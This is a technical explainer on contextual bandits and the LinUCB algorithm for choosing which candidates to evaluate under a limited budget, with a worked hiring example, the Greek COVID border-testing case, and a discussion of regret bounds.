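# Contextual bandits for deciding which candidates to evaluate under a limited budget: LinUCB and uncertainty-driven allocation

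## What is a contextual bandit, and how does it spend evaluations?

A contextual bandit is a decision problem in which an algorithm makes a series of choices and, after each one, learns only the outcome of the option it chose. Before each choice, it sees some features of the options, called the context. After each choice, it receives a numerical reward, and it aims for a large total reward. The problem grew out of the multi-armed bandit, which has no features. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces that name to a gambler facing several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay differently. This is why each option is called an "arm". Websites use bandit algorithms to pick articles and advertisements, and anyone who has many candidates but can evaluate only a few faces the same problem. An evaluation here is any act that uses part of a limited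 budget to reveal a candidate's outcome, such as a medical test, a job interview, or a check on a proposed answer.

Greece faced this problem at its borders in the summer of 2020. An estimated 41,830 households arrived in or passed through the country every day, and according to Medical Xpress (2021), Greece tested about 17% of them, or some 7,100 households, for COVID-19. Infected travellers without symptoms look like everyone else, but the authorities knew each traveller's country, region, age and gender. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta worked with the Greek government to build Eva, a system that used recent test results to decide whom to test next (*Designing the Greek COVID-19 Testing System*). Today's testing decisions determine tomorrow's data, as the University of Pennsylvania's *Targeted COVID-19 Testing at the Greek Border* notes. If nobody from a region takes a test, nobody learns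 whether the region has become dangerous, so Eva also used some tests on kinds of traveller about whom it had little data.

According to Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021), Eva found 1.85 times as many asymptomatic cases as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on epidemiological metrics. Random testing is a weak baseline, so the comparison with epidemiological policies is more informative. But it does not isolate the value of testing in order to learn, because Eva also had the border's own test results.

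### The round, and what it costs to choose badly

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, the paper that introduced the LinUCB algorithm, set out the problem as a sequence of rounds. In round t:

1. The algorithm observes the available arms and, for each arm a, a vector of features x.
2. It chooses one arm, a(t), on the basis of these features and of everything it has seen in earlier rounds.
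3. It observes the reward of a(t), and of no other arm.
4. It updates its estimates and goes on to the next round.

Step 3 is partial feedback, though Slivkins calls it bandit feedback and keeps "partial" for cases in which the algorithm also learns something about other arms. Because of this feedback, the algorithm's choices affect which data it collects. An arm that looked poor after two unlucky rounds may never be chosen again, so its inaccurate estimate is never corrected.

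One way to repair such data is to choose arms at random. Langford and Zhang, in *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, pick one of k arms with equal probability, record k times the observed reward for that arm, and record zero for all the others. Each arm has a 1/k chance of selection, so its recorded value is on average (1/k) × k × r = r, the true reward. Random rounds thus give an unbiased estimate of every arm's reward, including those of arms that weren't chosen. However, these rounds earn only the average reward across arms. Epoch-greedy also learns nothing from the rounds in which it plays the arm it currently estimates to be best, because those samples are biased towards arms it already rated highly. This is a drawback when the evaluation budget is limited.

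Choosing what looks best now is exploitation; choosing in order to learn is exploration. Regret measures how well an algorithm balances the two. Li and colleagues define it over T rounds as

R(T) = E[ Σ r(t, a\*(t)) ] − E[ Σ r(t, a(t)) ],

where both sums run from t = 1 to T, r(t, a) is the reward of arm a in round t, and a\*(t) is the arm with the highest expected reward in that round, given the context. Suppose that 3% of travellers from one region carry the virus and 1% from another. Each test that goes to the second region while travellers from the first are waiting adds 0.02 to the regret, and a thousand such tests cost 20 missed infections on average. Luck does not enter into it: a test on a traveller from the first region adds nothing, even if it comes back negative.

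Nobody can compute regret at a real border, because that would require knowing the best choice. Regret is used in proofs and simulations, mainly to see how fast it grows with the number of rounds, T. If it grows in proportion to T, the average loss per round stays constant, whereas if it grows like √T or ln T, the average loss shrinks towards zero.

### Candidates as arms, or "evaluate" and "skip"

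There are two ways to turn the evaluation of candidates into a bandit problem, and they suit different situations.

In one setup, each candidate is an arm. All the candidates are available at once, and the algorithm scores them and evaluates the one with the highest score. In news recommendation, for example, Li and colleagues treat the articles in the current pool as arms, show one to each visitor and count a click as a reward of 1. The setup also fits job applications that all arrived before a deadline, and twenty proposed answers to one question when there is time to check three.

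In the other setup, candidates come one at a time and there are two arms, "evaluate" and "skip". This fits applicants who apply on a rolling basis, or AI answers that someone must check or let through as they appear. *COVID-19* (2020), a paper on allocating test kits, uses this setup. The actions are to test a person or not, and the reward for not testing can stay fixed at 0. Robbins described a similar problem in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952). He imagined a player who pays a fixed amount c for each toss of either of two coins, and who may stop once it seems fairly certain that neither coin pays c on average. He noted that stopping then works like a third option whose value the player already knows.

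Choosing which travellers to test can fit either setting. A planner who can see all of the day's arrivals chooses from a pool, though she picks thousands at once and the textbook round allows only one. An officer at the desk can only decide whether to test each traveller or let them through.

Candidates in a pool are compared with each other, while each candidate in a stream is compared with a threshold. The threshold has to reflect the resources an evaluation uses, because if evaluations used none, any candidate that might succeed would be worth evaluating. Skipping a candidate also produces no result to learn from. If the estimate for some kind of candidate falls below the threshold by chance, the bandit skips every later candidate of that kind and never gets the results that could correct the estimate.

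Both formulations face another difficulty when each candidate can be evaluated only once. An algorithm can learn about an article directly because thousands of visitors can see it, but employers don't interview the same applicant thousands of times. The algorithm can use one interview to learn about the next applicant only through the features the two share, so the contextual version of the problem is the relevant one for most evaluation budgets.

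### Uncertainty that data removes, and noise that it does not

Machine learning researchers often distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about a candidate. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about its expected reward, which more data can reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, is the chance variation in the outcome that would remain even if the expected reward were known exactly.

If 2% of a group of travellers are infected, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 1.4 percentage points after 100 tests, which is large relative to the rate itself, and 0.14 percentage points after 10,000. The next traveller's result is still either 0 or 1, with the same standard deviation of 0.14 as before any tests were done.

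Only the reducible part of the uncertainty is a reason to explore. An algorithm that sought out unpredictable outcomes would keep using its evaluations on candidates whose results resemble coin flips, long after it had learned that the coin was fair. Noise still matters indirectly, because it takes more evaluations to estimate the average of noisier outcomes. What counts as noise also depends on which features are recorded. Two travellers of the same age, gender and region may have spent their week very differently, and more tests will not reveal that difference, but another question on the entry form might.

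Reducible uncertainty can also increase again. Infection rates change, so last month's results are weak evidence about this week's arrivals. This is presumably why the University of Pennsylvania group used a "nonstationary" algorithm, which is designed for rewards that change over time.

### ε-greedy and the upper confidence bound

The simplest rule that explores at all is ε-greedy. Write μ̂(a) for the average reward so far from arm a. Then

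- with probability 1 − ε, choose the arm with the largest μ̂(a);
- with probability ε, choose an arm uniformly at random.

With a constant ε, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If there are two arms, one 0.1 better than the other, and ε is 0.1, random choice picks the worse arm in 5% of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds that adds 50 to the regret, on top of any loss from misjudging which arm is better. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that shrinking ε like 1/n, where n is the round number, reduces regret to the order of ln n. But their schedule requires a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the runner-up, which people still looking for the best arm seldom have.

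An upper confidence bound rule (UCB) puts the exploration where the ignorance is. The version that Auer and colleagues call UCB1 tries each arm once and from then on chooses

a(t) = argmax over a of [ μ̂(a) + √( 2 ln t / n(a) ) ],

where n(a) is the number of times the algorithm has chosen arm a. An arm can score well because its average is high or because few rounds have gone to it. The form of the second term comes from a standard inequality. For n(a) independent rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that their average falls short of the true mean by more than c is at most exp(−2 n(a) c²). Put c = √(2 ln t / n(a)) and that chance is at most 1/t⁴. The score is therefore almost always an overestimate of the arm's true mean.

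Overestimating every arm limits how often UCB1 chooses a bad one, because an arm's margin narrows as it is chosen more. Suppose the estimates are all within their margins, and UCB1 chooses an arm a whose mean is Δ below the best. Arm a's score is at least the best arm's score, which is at least the best arm's mean. Arm a's score is also at most its own mean plus twice its margin. So Δ ≤ 2√(2 ln t / n(a)), which rearranges to n(a) ≤ 8 ln t / Δ².

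UCB1 can give a worse arm many trials. Suppose that after 500 rounds arm A has an average of 0.30 from 450 trials and arm B an average of 0.20 from 50. A's score is 0.30 + 0.17 = 0.47 and B's is 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70, so UCB1 chooses B, and if the averages hold it keeps choosing B until B has had nearly 180 trials. With a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound 8 ln t / Δ² allows about 7,400 choices of the worse arm. The guarantee is therefore very weak for a budget of that size, though UCB1 may do better in practice.

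UCB does not always beat random exploration. In Auer and colleagues' simulations on seven test problems with 2 or 10 arms, an optimally tuned, decaying ε-greedy almost always performed best. It got worse quickly when the tuning was off, and it also did worse when there were many inferior arms of differing quality, because it explores them all equally. They also tested UCB1-Tuned, which replaces UCB1's margin with √( (ln t / n(a)) × min{1/4, V(a)} ), where V(a) is an upper estimate of the variance of the arm's rewards. This is the right way to account for noise, because the variance estimate multiplies a term that still shrinks as n(a) grows. UCB1-Tuned clearly outperformed UCB1 in essentially every experiment and came close to well-tuned ε-greedy, though they could not prove a regret bound for it.

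### From two coins to linear features

Work on bandits goes back to William Thompson's 1933 paper, which was motivated by medical trials, but Robbins's 1952 paper gave the problem its usual form. He asked how to toss two coins of unknown bias n times to collect the most heads, with each head paying a dollar. Picking one coin at random and sticking to it can cost up to 50 cents a toss on average, compared with always tossing the better coin. Staying with a coin after heads and switching after tails costs at most 17.2 cents a toss in the long run. He then gave a rule whose loss per toss goes to zero. It tosses each coin at certain fixed times, which become rarer, and otherwise tosses the coin with the better average so far. This rule is an ancestor of ε-greedy with a falling ε.

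According to Auer and colleagues, Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that the number of times a good rule must choose an inferior arm grows at least like ln n / D, where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how easily that arm's rewards can be distinguished from the best arm's. This limits how small the loss can get. Lai and Robbins also found rules that reach this limit as n grows, but those rules were hard to compute. UCB1, introduced in 2002, fits on one line and has a logarithmic bound on the loss at every n.

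UCB1 doesn't use features, but one can run a separate copy of it for every context. *Stochastic Contextual Bandits with Known Reward Functions* (2016) shows that with M contexts and K arms, the regret of this approach grows like MK ln n, because nothing learned in one context carries over to another. Fifty countries, five age bands and two genders already make 500 contexts.

The solution is to assume that rewards depend on the features in a simple way. Auer (2002), in *Using Confidence Bounds for Exploitation-Exploration Trade-Offs*, assumed that expected reward is a linear function of the features and improved the regret from order T^(3/4) to T^(1/2). Ignoring constants, this reduces regret over 10,000 rounds from 1,000 to 100. His algorithm, LinRel, applies confidence bounds to regression. Epoch-greedy, presented in 2007 and usually cited as 2008, makes no linear assumption and works with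 any supervised learning method, but its worst-case bound is weaker, of order T^(2/3). It measures regret against the best rule in a given class, which may itself be poor. Chu, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, credit Langford and Zhang with the name "contextual bandit", though statisticians had been writing about "bandit problems with covariates" since 1979.

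LinRel decomposes a matrix into its eigenvectors, a step that Chu and colleagues describe as harder to implement and possibly less numerically stable than ordinary regression. LinUCB, introduced in 2010, kept the linear assumption but replaced that step with ridge regression, which gives both the predicted reward and the margin around it in closed form.

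## How does LinUCB choose the next candidate?

LinUCB scores each available candidate by adding an uncertainty bonus to its predicted reward, then chooses the candidate with the highest score. Li and colleagues published two versions. Algorithm 1 gives each arm (here, a candidate) its own coefficients, and Algorithm 2 adds coefficients shared by all arms. Chu and colleagues later analysed a version in which all coefficients are shared. The choice of version matters a great deal when each candidate gets only one evaluation, because Algorithm 1 then learns nothing it can use for later choices.

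### Algorithm 1, step by step

Algorithm 1 assumes that the expected reward of arm a is a weighted sum of its features:

E[ r(t, a) | x ] = x'θ\*(a) = x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + … + x_dθ_d.

Here x is a vector of d features, and θ\*(a) contains the arm's true, unknown coefficients. Li and colleagues call this model "disjoint" because the arms share no coefficients. In their news application, x had six entries. Five measured how closely the visitor resembled each of five groups of readers, and the sixth was a constant 1. Each article therefore had six coefficients, one for its general appeal and one for its appeal to each group.

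For each arm, the algorithm stores a d × d matrix A and a vector b of length d. A round goes as follows:

1. Observe the features x of every available arm.
2. For any arm that is new, set A to the identity matrix I (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) and b to zero.
3. For every arm, compute the estimated coefficients θ̂ = A⁻¹b.
4. For every arm, compute the score p = x'θ̂ + α√(x'A⁻¹x).
5. Choose the arm with the highest score, breaking ties arbitrarily, and observe its reward r.
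6. For the chosen arm only, replace A with A + xx' and b with b + rx.

In step 6, xx' is the d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is xᵢxⱼ. After an arm has been chosen several times, its A equals I plus the sum of these matrices, so A records the kinds of context in which the arm was chosen. Only b includes the rewards. A and b stay the same size however long the algorithm runs, and the algorithm can discard the individual observations.

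Step 3 is ridge regression. The vector A⁻¹b is the θ that minimises

Σ (rᵢ − xᵢ'θ)² + ‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the arm's past observations. The first term is the squared error of ordinary least squares. The second, the sum of the squared coefficients, is a penalty that pulls the estimates towards zero. Without it, an arm with six coefficients and four observations would have infinitely many perfect fits, and the matrix would have no inverse. With it, the algorithm has a usable estimate from the first round, at the price of some bias.

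The simplest case has a single feature that always equals 1. After n choices of an arm with total reward s, A is n + 1 and b is s, so the score is

s/(n + 1) + α/√(n + 1).

This is close to the UCB1 score. The average is slightly lower, as if the arm had had one extra trial with a reward of 0. More importantly, the bonus contains no ln t. Under UCB1, the score of an arm that isn't being chosen rises slowly until the algorithm tries it again. Under LinUCB with a fixed α, that score stays the same, so an arm with unluckily low early rewards may never be tried again. Varying contexts reduce this danger, since the bonus is larger for an unfamiliar kind of visitor.

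The score in step 4 combines exploitation, through its first part, the prediction, with exploration, through the confidence width √(x'A⁻¹x). Under certain conditions on the data, the true expected reward is very likely to lie within α widths of the prediction, so the score is an optimistic but plausible estimate. The parameter α is the only input to Algorithm 1. The algorithm uses randomness only to break ties, so without a tie the same data always lead to the same choice.

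Later presentations often add a second parameter, λ. *Selective Reviews of Bandit Problems in AI via a Statistical View* (2024), for example, starts A at λI instead of I. A larger λ penalizes the coefficients more heavily, but it also reduces the initial uncertainty, because a new arm's width is ‖x‖/√λ, where ‖x‖ is the length of its feature vector. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 makes that width about 3.2 times as large, and doubling every feature doubles it. An α that worked on one dataset may therefore lead to far too much or too little exploration on another whose features have a different scale. Li and colleagues scaled their raw feature vectors to length 1, and Chu and colleagues assume a length of at most 1.

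### Why one-off candidates need common coefficients

Separate coefficients for each arm work when the same arms keep coming back, as news articles do. Arms also recur in other applications. *A-IC3* (2026) uses LinUCB inside a hardware verification program, where the arms are a fixed set of configurations that the program chooses among extremely often. Fang, Wei and Chen (2026), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds Through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration*, treat several language models as arms and choose which one should work next on a problem, using a numerical representation of the problem's text as the context. They found that even with recurring arms, the few rounds spent on a single problem gave too little data to estimate each model's abilities, so they first had every model answer an auxiliary set of questions with known answers.

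A job applicant or a proposed answer to a question usually gets one evaluation. If each such candidate is an arm in Algorithm 1, the algorithm has no data on it when scoring it. Its A is I and its b is zero, so its predicted reward is 0, its width is ‖x‖ and its score is α‖x‖. Evaluating the candidate updates only its own A and b, which won't be used again, so the other candidates' scores don't change.

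The lengths of the feature vectors thus determine the order of evaluation before the first result arrives. If all the vectors have length 1, all candidates tie, and the algorithm picks arbitrarily until the budget runs out. Changing α does not help, because it multiplies all the scores equally.

Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2008) noted a more general form of this problem in *Linearly Parameterized Bandits*: most policies that treat arms as independent have to try each one at least once, which is impractical when there are many. *Delightful Exploration* (2026) proves that if there are at least as many arms as rounds, a UCB rule that gives untried arms an infinite score picks a new arm in every round. When each candidate can be evaluated only once, picking a new one every round is unavoidable, but Algorithm 1 has no informed way to decide which one.

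The remedy is to use one coefficient vector for everybody:

E[ r | x ] = x'θ\*.

All candidates now share one A, one b and one θ̂. The steps are otherwise those of Algorithm 1, but each evaluation in step 6 updates the shared A and b, so it can change the score of every remaining candidate. According to *Linear Bandit algorithms using the Bootstrap* (2016), the advantage of attaching rewards to features instead of arms is that an algorithm can learn about arms it has never tried.

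The same form applies when candidates arrive one at a time. The two arms are then "evaluate" and "skip". Because "evaluate" recurs in every round, Algorithm 1 would keep a single coefficient vector for it and update that vector after every evaluation, whoever the candidate was. If skipping has a known value c, the rule is to evaluate whenever x'θ̂ + α√(x'A⁻¹x) exceeds c.

Common coefficients are useful only if the features describe properties that candidates can share. If x merely identifies the candidate, with a 1 in that candidate's own position and zeros elsewhere, each candidate has its own coefficient and nothing learned about one carries over to another. *AdaLinUCB* (2019) points out that one can rewrite any disjoint model with a finite number of arms as a common-coefficient model in this way, by stacking the arms' coefficient vectors into one long vector. Features of the visitor alone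 don't work either, because they are the same for every article in the pool, so under common coefficients every article gets the same score.

### A worked example with three applicants

Suppose an employer describes each applicant by two numbers, for experience in sales and experience in programming, scaled so that every feature vector has length 1. She has interviewed four applicants whose experience was all in sales, x = (1, 0). Three interviews went well and one did not, with outcomes 1, 0, 1 and 1. Each of these interviews added 1 to the top-left entry of A and nothing to the other entries, so with λ = 1

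A = diag(5, 1), b = (3, 0), θ̂ = (3/5, 0/1) = (0.6, 0).

The notation diag(5, 1) means a matrix with 5 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Three of the four interviews went well, a rate of 0.75, but the penalty reduces the estimate to 0.6. The coefficient for programming is 0 only because it started there.

Three applicants remain. P has worked only in sales, Q only in programming, and R in both, with feature vector x = (0.6, 0.8). Because A is diagonal, an applicant's squared width is the sum of their squared features, each divided by the matching diagonal entry of A. For R, the squared width is 0.36/5 + 0.64/1 = 0.712, so the width is 0.844.

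| Applicant | x | Predicted outcome | Width | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 1 | Score, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.447 | **0.824** | 1.047 | 1.942 |
| Q | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | **3.000** |
| R | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.844 | 0.782 | **1.204** | 2.891 |

At α = 0.5, the algorithm chooses P, who has the best prediction. At α = 1, it chooses R, who ranks second in both prediction and uncertainty. At α = 3, it chooses Q, whose prediction is most uncertain. The choice changes from P to R at an α of about 0.61 and from R to Q at about 2.30. Whatever the value of ε, ε-greedy would choose R only by chance, because it takes either the applicant with the best prediction or a random one.

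The employer interviews R at α = 1, and the interview goes badly, so r = 0. The update adds xx' to A and leaves b as it was:

A = [5.36, 0.48; 0.48, 1.64], b = (3, 0), θ̂ ≈ (0.575, −0.168),

with a semicolon between the rows of the matrix. The estimate for sales has hardly moved, while the one for programming has fallen from 0 to −0.168. To see why, write A and θ̂ for the values before the interview. The change in the coefficients is then

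A⁻¹x × (r − x'θ̂) / (1 + x'A⁻¹x) = (0.12, 0.8) × (0 − 0.36) / 1.712 ≈ (−0.025, −0.168).

The prediction for R was 0.36 too high. Multiplying by A⁻¹ assigns most of the correction to programming, because four interviews already support the estimate for sales and none supports the estimate for programming. This split is reasonable, though one bad interview is weak evidence. The new prediction for Q is −0.168, which is impossible as a success rate. This can happen because the linear model doesn't limit predictions to between 0 and 1.

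Q's width has also changed, even though nobody has interviewed Q. For any applicant with features q, the squared width after an evaluation at x is

q'A⁻¹q − (q'A⁻¹x)² / (1 + x'A⁻¹x),

again with the old A on the right. For Q this is 1 − 0.8²/1.712 = 0.626, so the width falls from 1 to 0.791. P's width falls only from 0.447 to 0.438, because there was less left to learn about sales. The formula subtracts a square, so no width can increase. It can stay the same, however: an interview with P instead of R would have left Q's width at exactly 1, since P and Q have no feature in common. The outcome r does not appear in the formula at all. A good interview would have reduced the widths by the same amounts as the bad one did.

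R has left the pool, and the new scores at α = 1 are 0.575 + 0.438 = 1.013 for P and −0.168 + 0.791 = 0.623 for Q, so the algorithm chooses P. If R's interview had gone well, θ̂ would have been about (0.645, 0.299), and the algorithm would have chosen Q, with a score of 1.090 against 1.083 for P. Under Algorithm 1, P, Q and R would all have scored exactly α at the start, and P and Q would still have scored α after R's interview.

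By LinUCB's estimates, interviewing R before P gave up 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24 in expected reward. That may be worth it for the information about programmers if the employer has hundreds of interviews left. But the score doesn't depend on how many interviews remain, so at α = 1 LinUCB would choose R even for the last one, when it is too late to use the information.

### The hybrid model

Common coefficients cannot capture what is peculiar to one arm. Two articles with the same topic tags have the same features, yet one may have a much better headline. For recurring arms, Li and colleagues therefore combine the two kinds of coefficient:

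E[ r(t, a) | z, x ] = z'β\* + x'θ\*(a).

All arms share the k coefficients in β\*, while each arm a has its own d coefficients in θ\*(a). In the news application, x again held the six visitor features, and z held the 36 products of those features with six article features. If a group of readers tends to like politics, β\* can represent that preference, and the algorithm can apply it to a political article no one has seen yet. The coefficients in θ\*(a) represent how article a differs from the shared pattern.

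Das and Sinha (2024), in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Hybrid Payoff*, show how to write this as one large regression. With K arms, give every observation a vector of k + dK entries. Put z in the first k places and x in the d places reserved for the chosen arm, and fill the rest with zeros. Ordinary LinUCB with common coefficients then applies. Algorithm 2 gets the same estimates without ever building the large matrix. It keeps a k × k matrix A₀ and a vector b₀ for the common part. For each arm it keeps A and b as before, plus a matrix B that sums the products xz' over the arm's observations. The estimates are

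β̂ = A₀⁻¹b₀ and θ̂(a) = A⁻¹(b − Bβ̂).

Since b − Bβ̂ equals the sum of x(r − z'β̂), the arm's own coefficients come from a ridge regression on the part of each reward that the common part does not predict. The common estimate β̂ also accounts for the part of each reward that the arm's own coefficients can explain, which is why the updates of A₀ and b₀ include corrections for B.

The confidence width has to include both kinds of uncertainty. Li and colleagues write its square as a sum of four terms, which regroup into two:

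s = x'A⁻¹x + w'A₀⁻¹w, where w = z − B'A⁻¹x.

The score is z'β̂ + x'θ̂(a) + α√s. The first term of s is the uncertainty about the arm's own coefficients, as in Algorithm 1, and the second is the additional uncertainty from estimating β\*. A new arm has B = 0 and θ̂(a) = 0, so its prediction is z'β̂. This improves on Algorithm 1, which predicts 0 for every new arm.

An employer could use the hybrid model for one-off applicants, but the individual coefficients wouldn't help. Suppose each applicant has one private coefficient, with x = 1, and z holds the two experience features. After a single evaluation, the corrections in Algorithm 2 reduce the contribution to A₀ from zz' to zz'/2, and the contribution to b₀ from rz to rz/2. Each interview counts half as much as it would without the private coefficient, because the model attributes part of the outcome to that coefficient. Every unseen applicant's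 squared width also increases by 1 because their private coefficient is unknown. In the example, the scores at α = 1 before R's interview become 1.655 for P, 1.414 for Q and 1.627 for R, so the algorithm chooses P instead of R. The extra bonus rewards learning a coefficient that no later decision can use. The private coefficient may describe applicants realistically, but it behaves like noise in deciding whom to evaluate and doesn't belong in the exploration bonus.

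When arms do recur, the best version depends on how much they have in common. In Das and Sinha's experiments, the disjoint version had the lowest regret when the arm-specific coefficients greatly outnumbered the common ones. In all other cases, including their real-world dataset, HyLinUCB had the lowest regret. It uses the stacked regression but changes the weight on the uncertainty term, which in the standard theory grows with the number of arms. That change was enough to beat both ordinary LinUCB and the disjoint version, so a poor α can cancel the benefit of a good model.

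*Robust Contextual Linear Bandits* (2022) uses a smaller hybrid that gives each arm just one number of its own besides the common coefficients. This is a sensible compromise when arms recur but each has little data, because a new arm adds one unknown instead of d.

### What the calculations cost

Li and colleagues note that the running time of Algorithm 1 grows in proportion to the number of arms and, at worst, with the cube of d, because inverting a d × d matrix takes on the order of d³ operations. Each round changes only the chosen arm's matrix, and adding xx' to it takes on the order of d² operations. They suggest storing the inverses and recomputing them periodically, which leaves the widths slightly out of date in between. Alternatively, the Sherman–Morrison formula, used above for Q's width, updates A⁻¹ directly and exactly, also in about d² operations.

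Fitting the hybrid model as one large regression would take far more computation than Algorithm 2. With 20 articles, 36 common coefficients and six per article, the stacked matrix has 156 rows, and inverting it takes roughly 156³, or 3.8 million, operations. Algorithm 2 inverts one 36 × 36 matrix and twenty 6 × 6 matrices, which takes about 51,000. If it also stores the inverses, the computation per round is of order d² + k², according to Li and colleagues. The smaller hybrid in *Robust Contextual Linear Bandits* allows a similar reduction, from order (d + K)³ to d²(d + K).

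Memory can be a tighter limit than time. Shustova, Samsonov and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable LinUCB*, tested the disjoint version on Amazon data, including a health-products dataset with 60,300 items. With 900 features and eight bytes per number, one matrix takes 6.5 megabytes, so one for each item would take about 390 gigabytes. Their PSI-LinUCB stores an approximation to each inverse, a diagonal matrix plus a correction of low rank r. With d features, this reduces the storage per arm and the average computation per update from order d² to order dr. On a subset of the health data, it matched the hit rate of exact LinUCB with 900 and with 2,500 features. With 16,900 features, where the exact versions could not run, its hit rate was 0.050, compared with 0.034 for the largest exact model. The approximation has no regret guarantee unless the true correction has rank r or less.

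Computation is seldom a problem for a pool of one-off candidates, because the version of LinUCB that shares coefficients across candidates needs only one matrix. Scoring 1,000 candidates with 100 features each takes about ten million multiplications. An ordinary computer can do this in a fraction of a second, so the algorithm can rescore the whole pool after every interview.

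## What does LinUCB's uncertainty term measure, and when can it be trusted?

The confidence width, √(x'A⁻¹x), measures how little the evaluations so far reveal about a candidate with features x, assuming expected outcomes are linear in the features. Li and colleagues interpret it as a margin of error, as a standard deviation, and as a guide to how much one would learn by evaluating the candidate. LinUCB's guarantees depend on the margin-of-error interpretation, and later papers had to repair a gap in the original argument for it.

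### Three readings of the width

As a margin of error, the width limits how far a prediction can be from the truth. Li and colleagues state that, for any x, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|x'θ̂ − E[r | x]| ≤ α√(x'A⁻¹x), where α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2).

The 1 in α allows for the bias from the ridge penalty, and the square root allows for noise in the outcomes. For 95% confidence α is 2.36, and for 99% it is 2.63. In the example with three applicants, P had a predicted outcome of 0.60 and a width of 0.447, so the 95% interval is 0.60 ± 1.05. This interval includes every possible success rate, which is reasonable after four interviews.

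The second interpretation of the width is Bayesian. Suppose the employer starts with a normal distribution for each coefficient, with mean 0 and variance 1, and outcomes vary around their expected values with variance 1. After she sees the data, her distribution for the coefficients is normal with mean θ̂ and covariance A⁻¹. The width then equals the standard deviation of a candidate's expected reward, and α is the number of standard deviations LinUCB adds to the prediction.

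A noise variance of 1 is much too large for outcomes that are either 0 or 1. If the noise and the prior both have standard deviation σ, the posterior standard deviation is σ times the width. At an infection rate of 2%, σ is 0.14, so an α of 1 adds about seven posterior standard deviations. This is one reason to expect good values of α to be small when successes are rare.

The third reading treats the width as a measure of information. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and an evaluation at x reduces the entropy of the distribution over the coefficients by ½ ln(1 + x'A⁻¹x). Before R's interview, this reduction was 0.09 for P, 0.27 for R and 0.35 for Q. A larger width always means more information, but the formula gives equal weight to information about any coefficient, whether or not it could affect a decision. Learning that a coefficient is −3 rather than −4 counts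 as much as learning that it is 0.6 rather than −0.4, although only the latter is likely to change who gets an interview.

### What the width leaves out

Because the width depends only on features, it stays the same however badly the outcomes fit the linear model.

Suppose the employer has interviewed 100 applicants with experience only in sales and 100 with experience only in programming, and 60% of each group did well. Then A = diag(101, 101). For R, who has both kinds of experience, the model predicts 0.83 with a width of 0.10, even though the employer has never interviewed anyone like R. The width is small because it rests on the linear model's assumption that the two effects add up. If only 40% of people who split their time between the two fields do well, the prediction is too high by more than four widths.

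A missing feature has a similar effect. Suppose half the sales applicants took a training course and do well 90% of the time, the others do well 30% of the time, and the application form doesn't ask about the course. The model correctly learns the average of 60%, and the width shrinks towards zero, but the prediction is off by 30 percentage points for every applicant. If the course closes, the average falls, but the width doesn't grow in response. A feature that means different things in different groups causes the same problem.

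The width also treats all outcomes as equally noisy. If a panel's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a hurried interviewer's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, one panel rating is as informative as 25 of the interviewer's. LinUCB adds the same xx' to A for either kind of rating. An α large enough for the noisiest outcomes keeps the margin of error valid but makes it far too wide for the others.

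### Why LinUCB's own choices undermine the original bound

Even if the model is right, the margin of error above assumes that the outcomes are independent of one another given the features in the data. LinUCB violates this assumption because it uses past outcomes to decide which features it sees next. In the example, LinUCB interviews P after R if R did badly, and Q if R did well. If the data show that Q came after R, then R must have done well, so R's result is no longer random given the features.

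Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, list the LinUCB paper among several that made this mistake. The error also matters for regret theory. Li and colleagues stated, without writing out a proof, that for a fixed set of K arms their algorithm's regret is of order √(KdT), ignoring logarithms.

Chu and colleagues, who include three of the four authors of the LinUCB paper, repaired the argument by changing the algorithm. Their SupLinUCB, adapted from a construction of Auer's, divides the past rounds into about ln T separate sets and never mixes their data. In each round it starts at stage s = 1 with all the arms, and calculates predictions and bonuses from set s alone:

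1. If every remaining arm's bonus is at most 1/√T, it chooses the arm with the highest score and adds the round to no set.
2. Otherwise, if every bonus is at most 2⁻ˢ, it drops the arms whose scores are more than 2¹⁻ˢ below the highest, and moves to stage s + 1.
3. Otherwise, it chooses an arm whose bonus exceeds 2⁻ˢ and adds the round to set s.

Whether a round joins set s depends on the features and on outcomes in earlier stages' sets, which determined the surviving arms. It doesn't depend on outcomes in set s itself, so those outcomes remain independent and the simple margin of error applies to them.

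With α = √(½ ln(2TK/δ)), SupLinUCB's regret is at most of order √(Td ln³(KT ln(T)/δ)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 rounds, 20 arms and δ = 0.05, the required α is only 2.8, regardless of the number of features. With six features, the regret bound for the same problem is about 17,800 before the unspecified constant, but the loss can't exceed 10,000 when rewards are between 0 and 1.

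SupLinUCB also wastes data, since each stage uses only its own observations. Chu and colleagues thought ordinary LinUCB was probably sufficient in practice, and SupLinUCB is best seen as a proof device. Their theorem also requires that the algorithm's choices do not affect which features are available later. A pool in which each candidate can be evaluated only once breaks this condition, because each evaluation removes a candidate.

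### A margin of error that allows for adaptive choices

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues barely changed the algorithm but proved a new margin of error. They assume that, given everything that happened before the outcome, including the choice of candidate, the noise η = r − x'θ\* has mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For outcomes between 0 and 1, σ = ½ is always large enough. The choice of candidate can depend on past outcomes in any way, and the pool can shrink.

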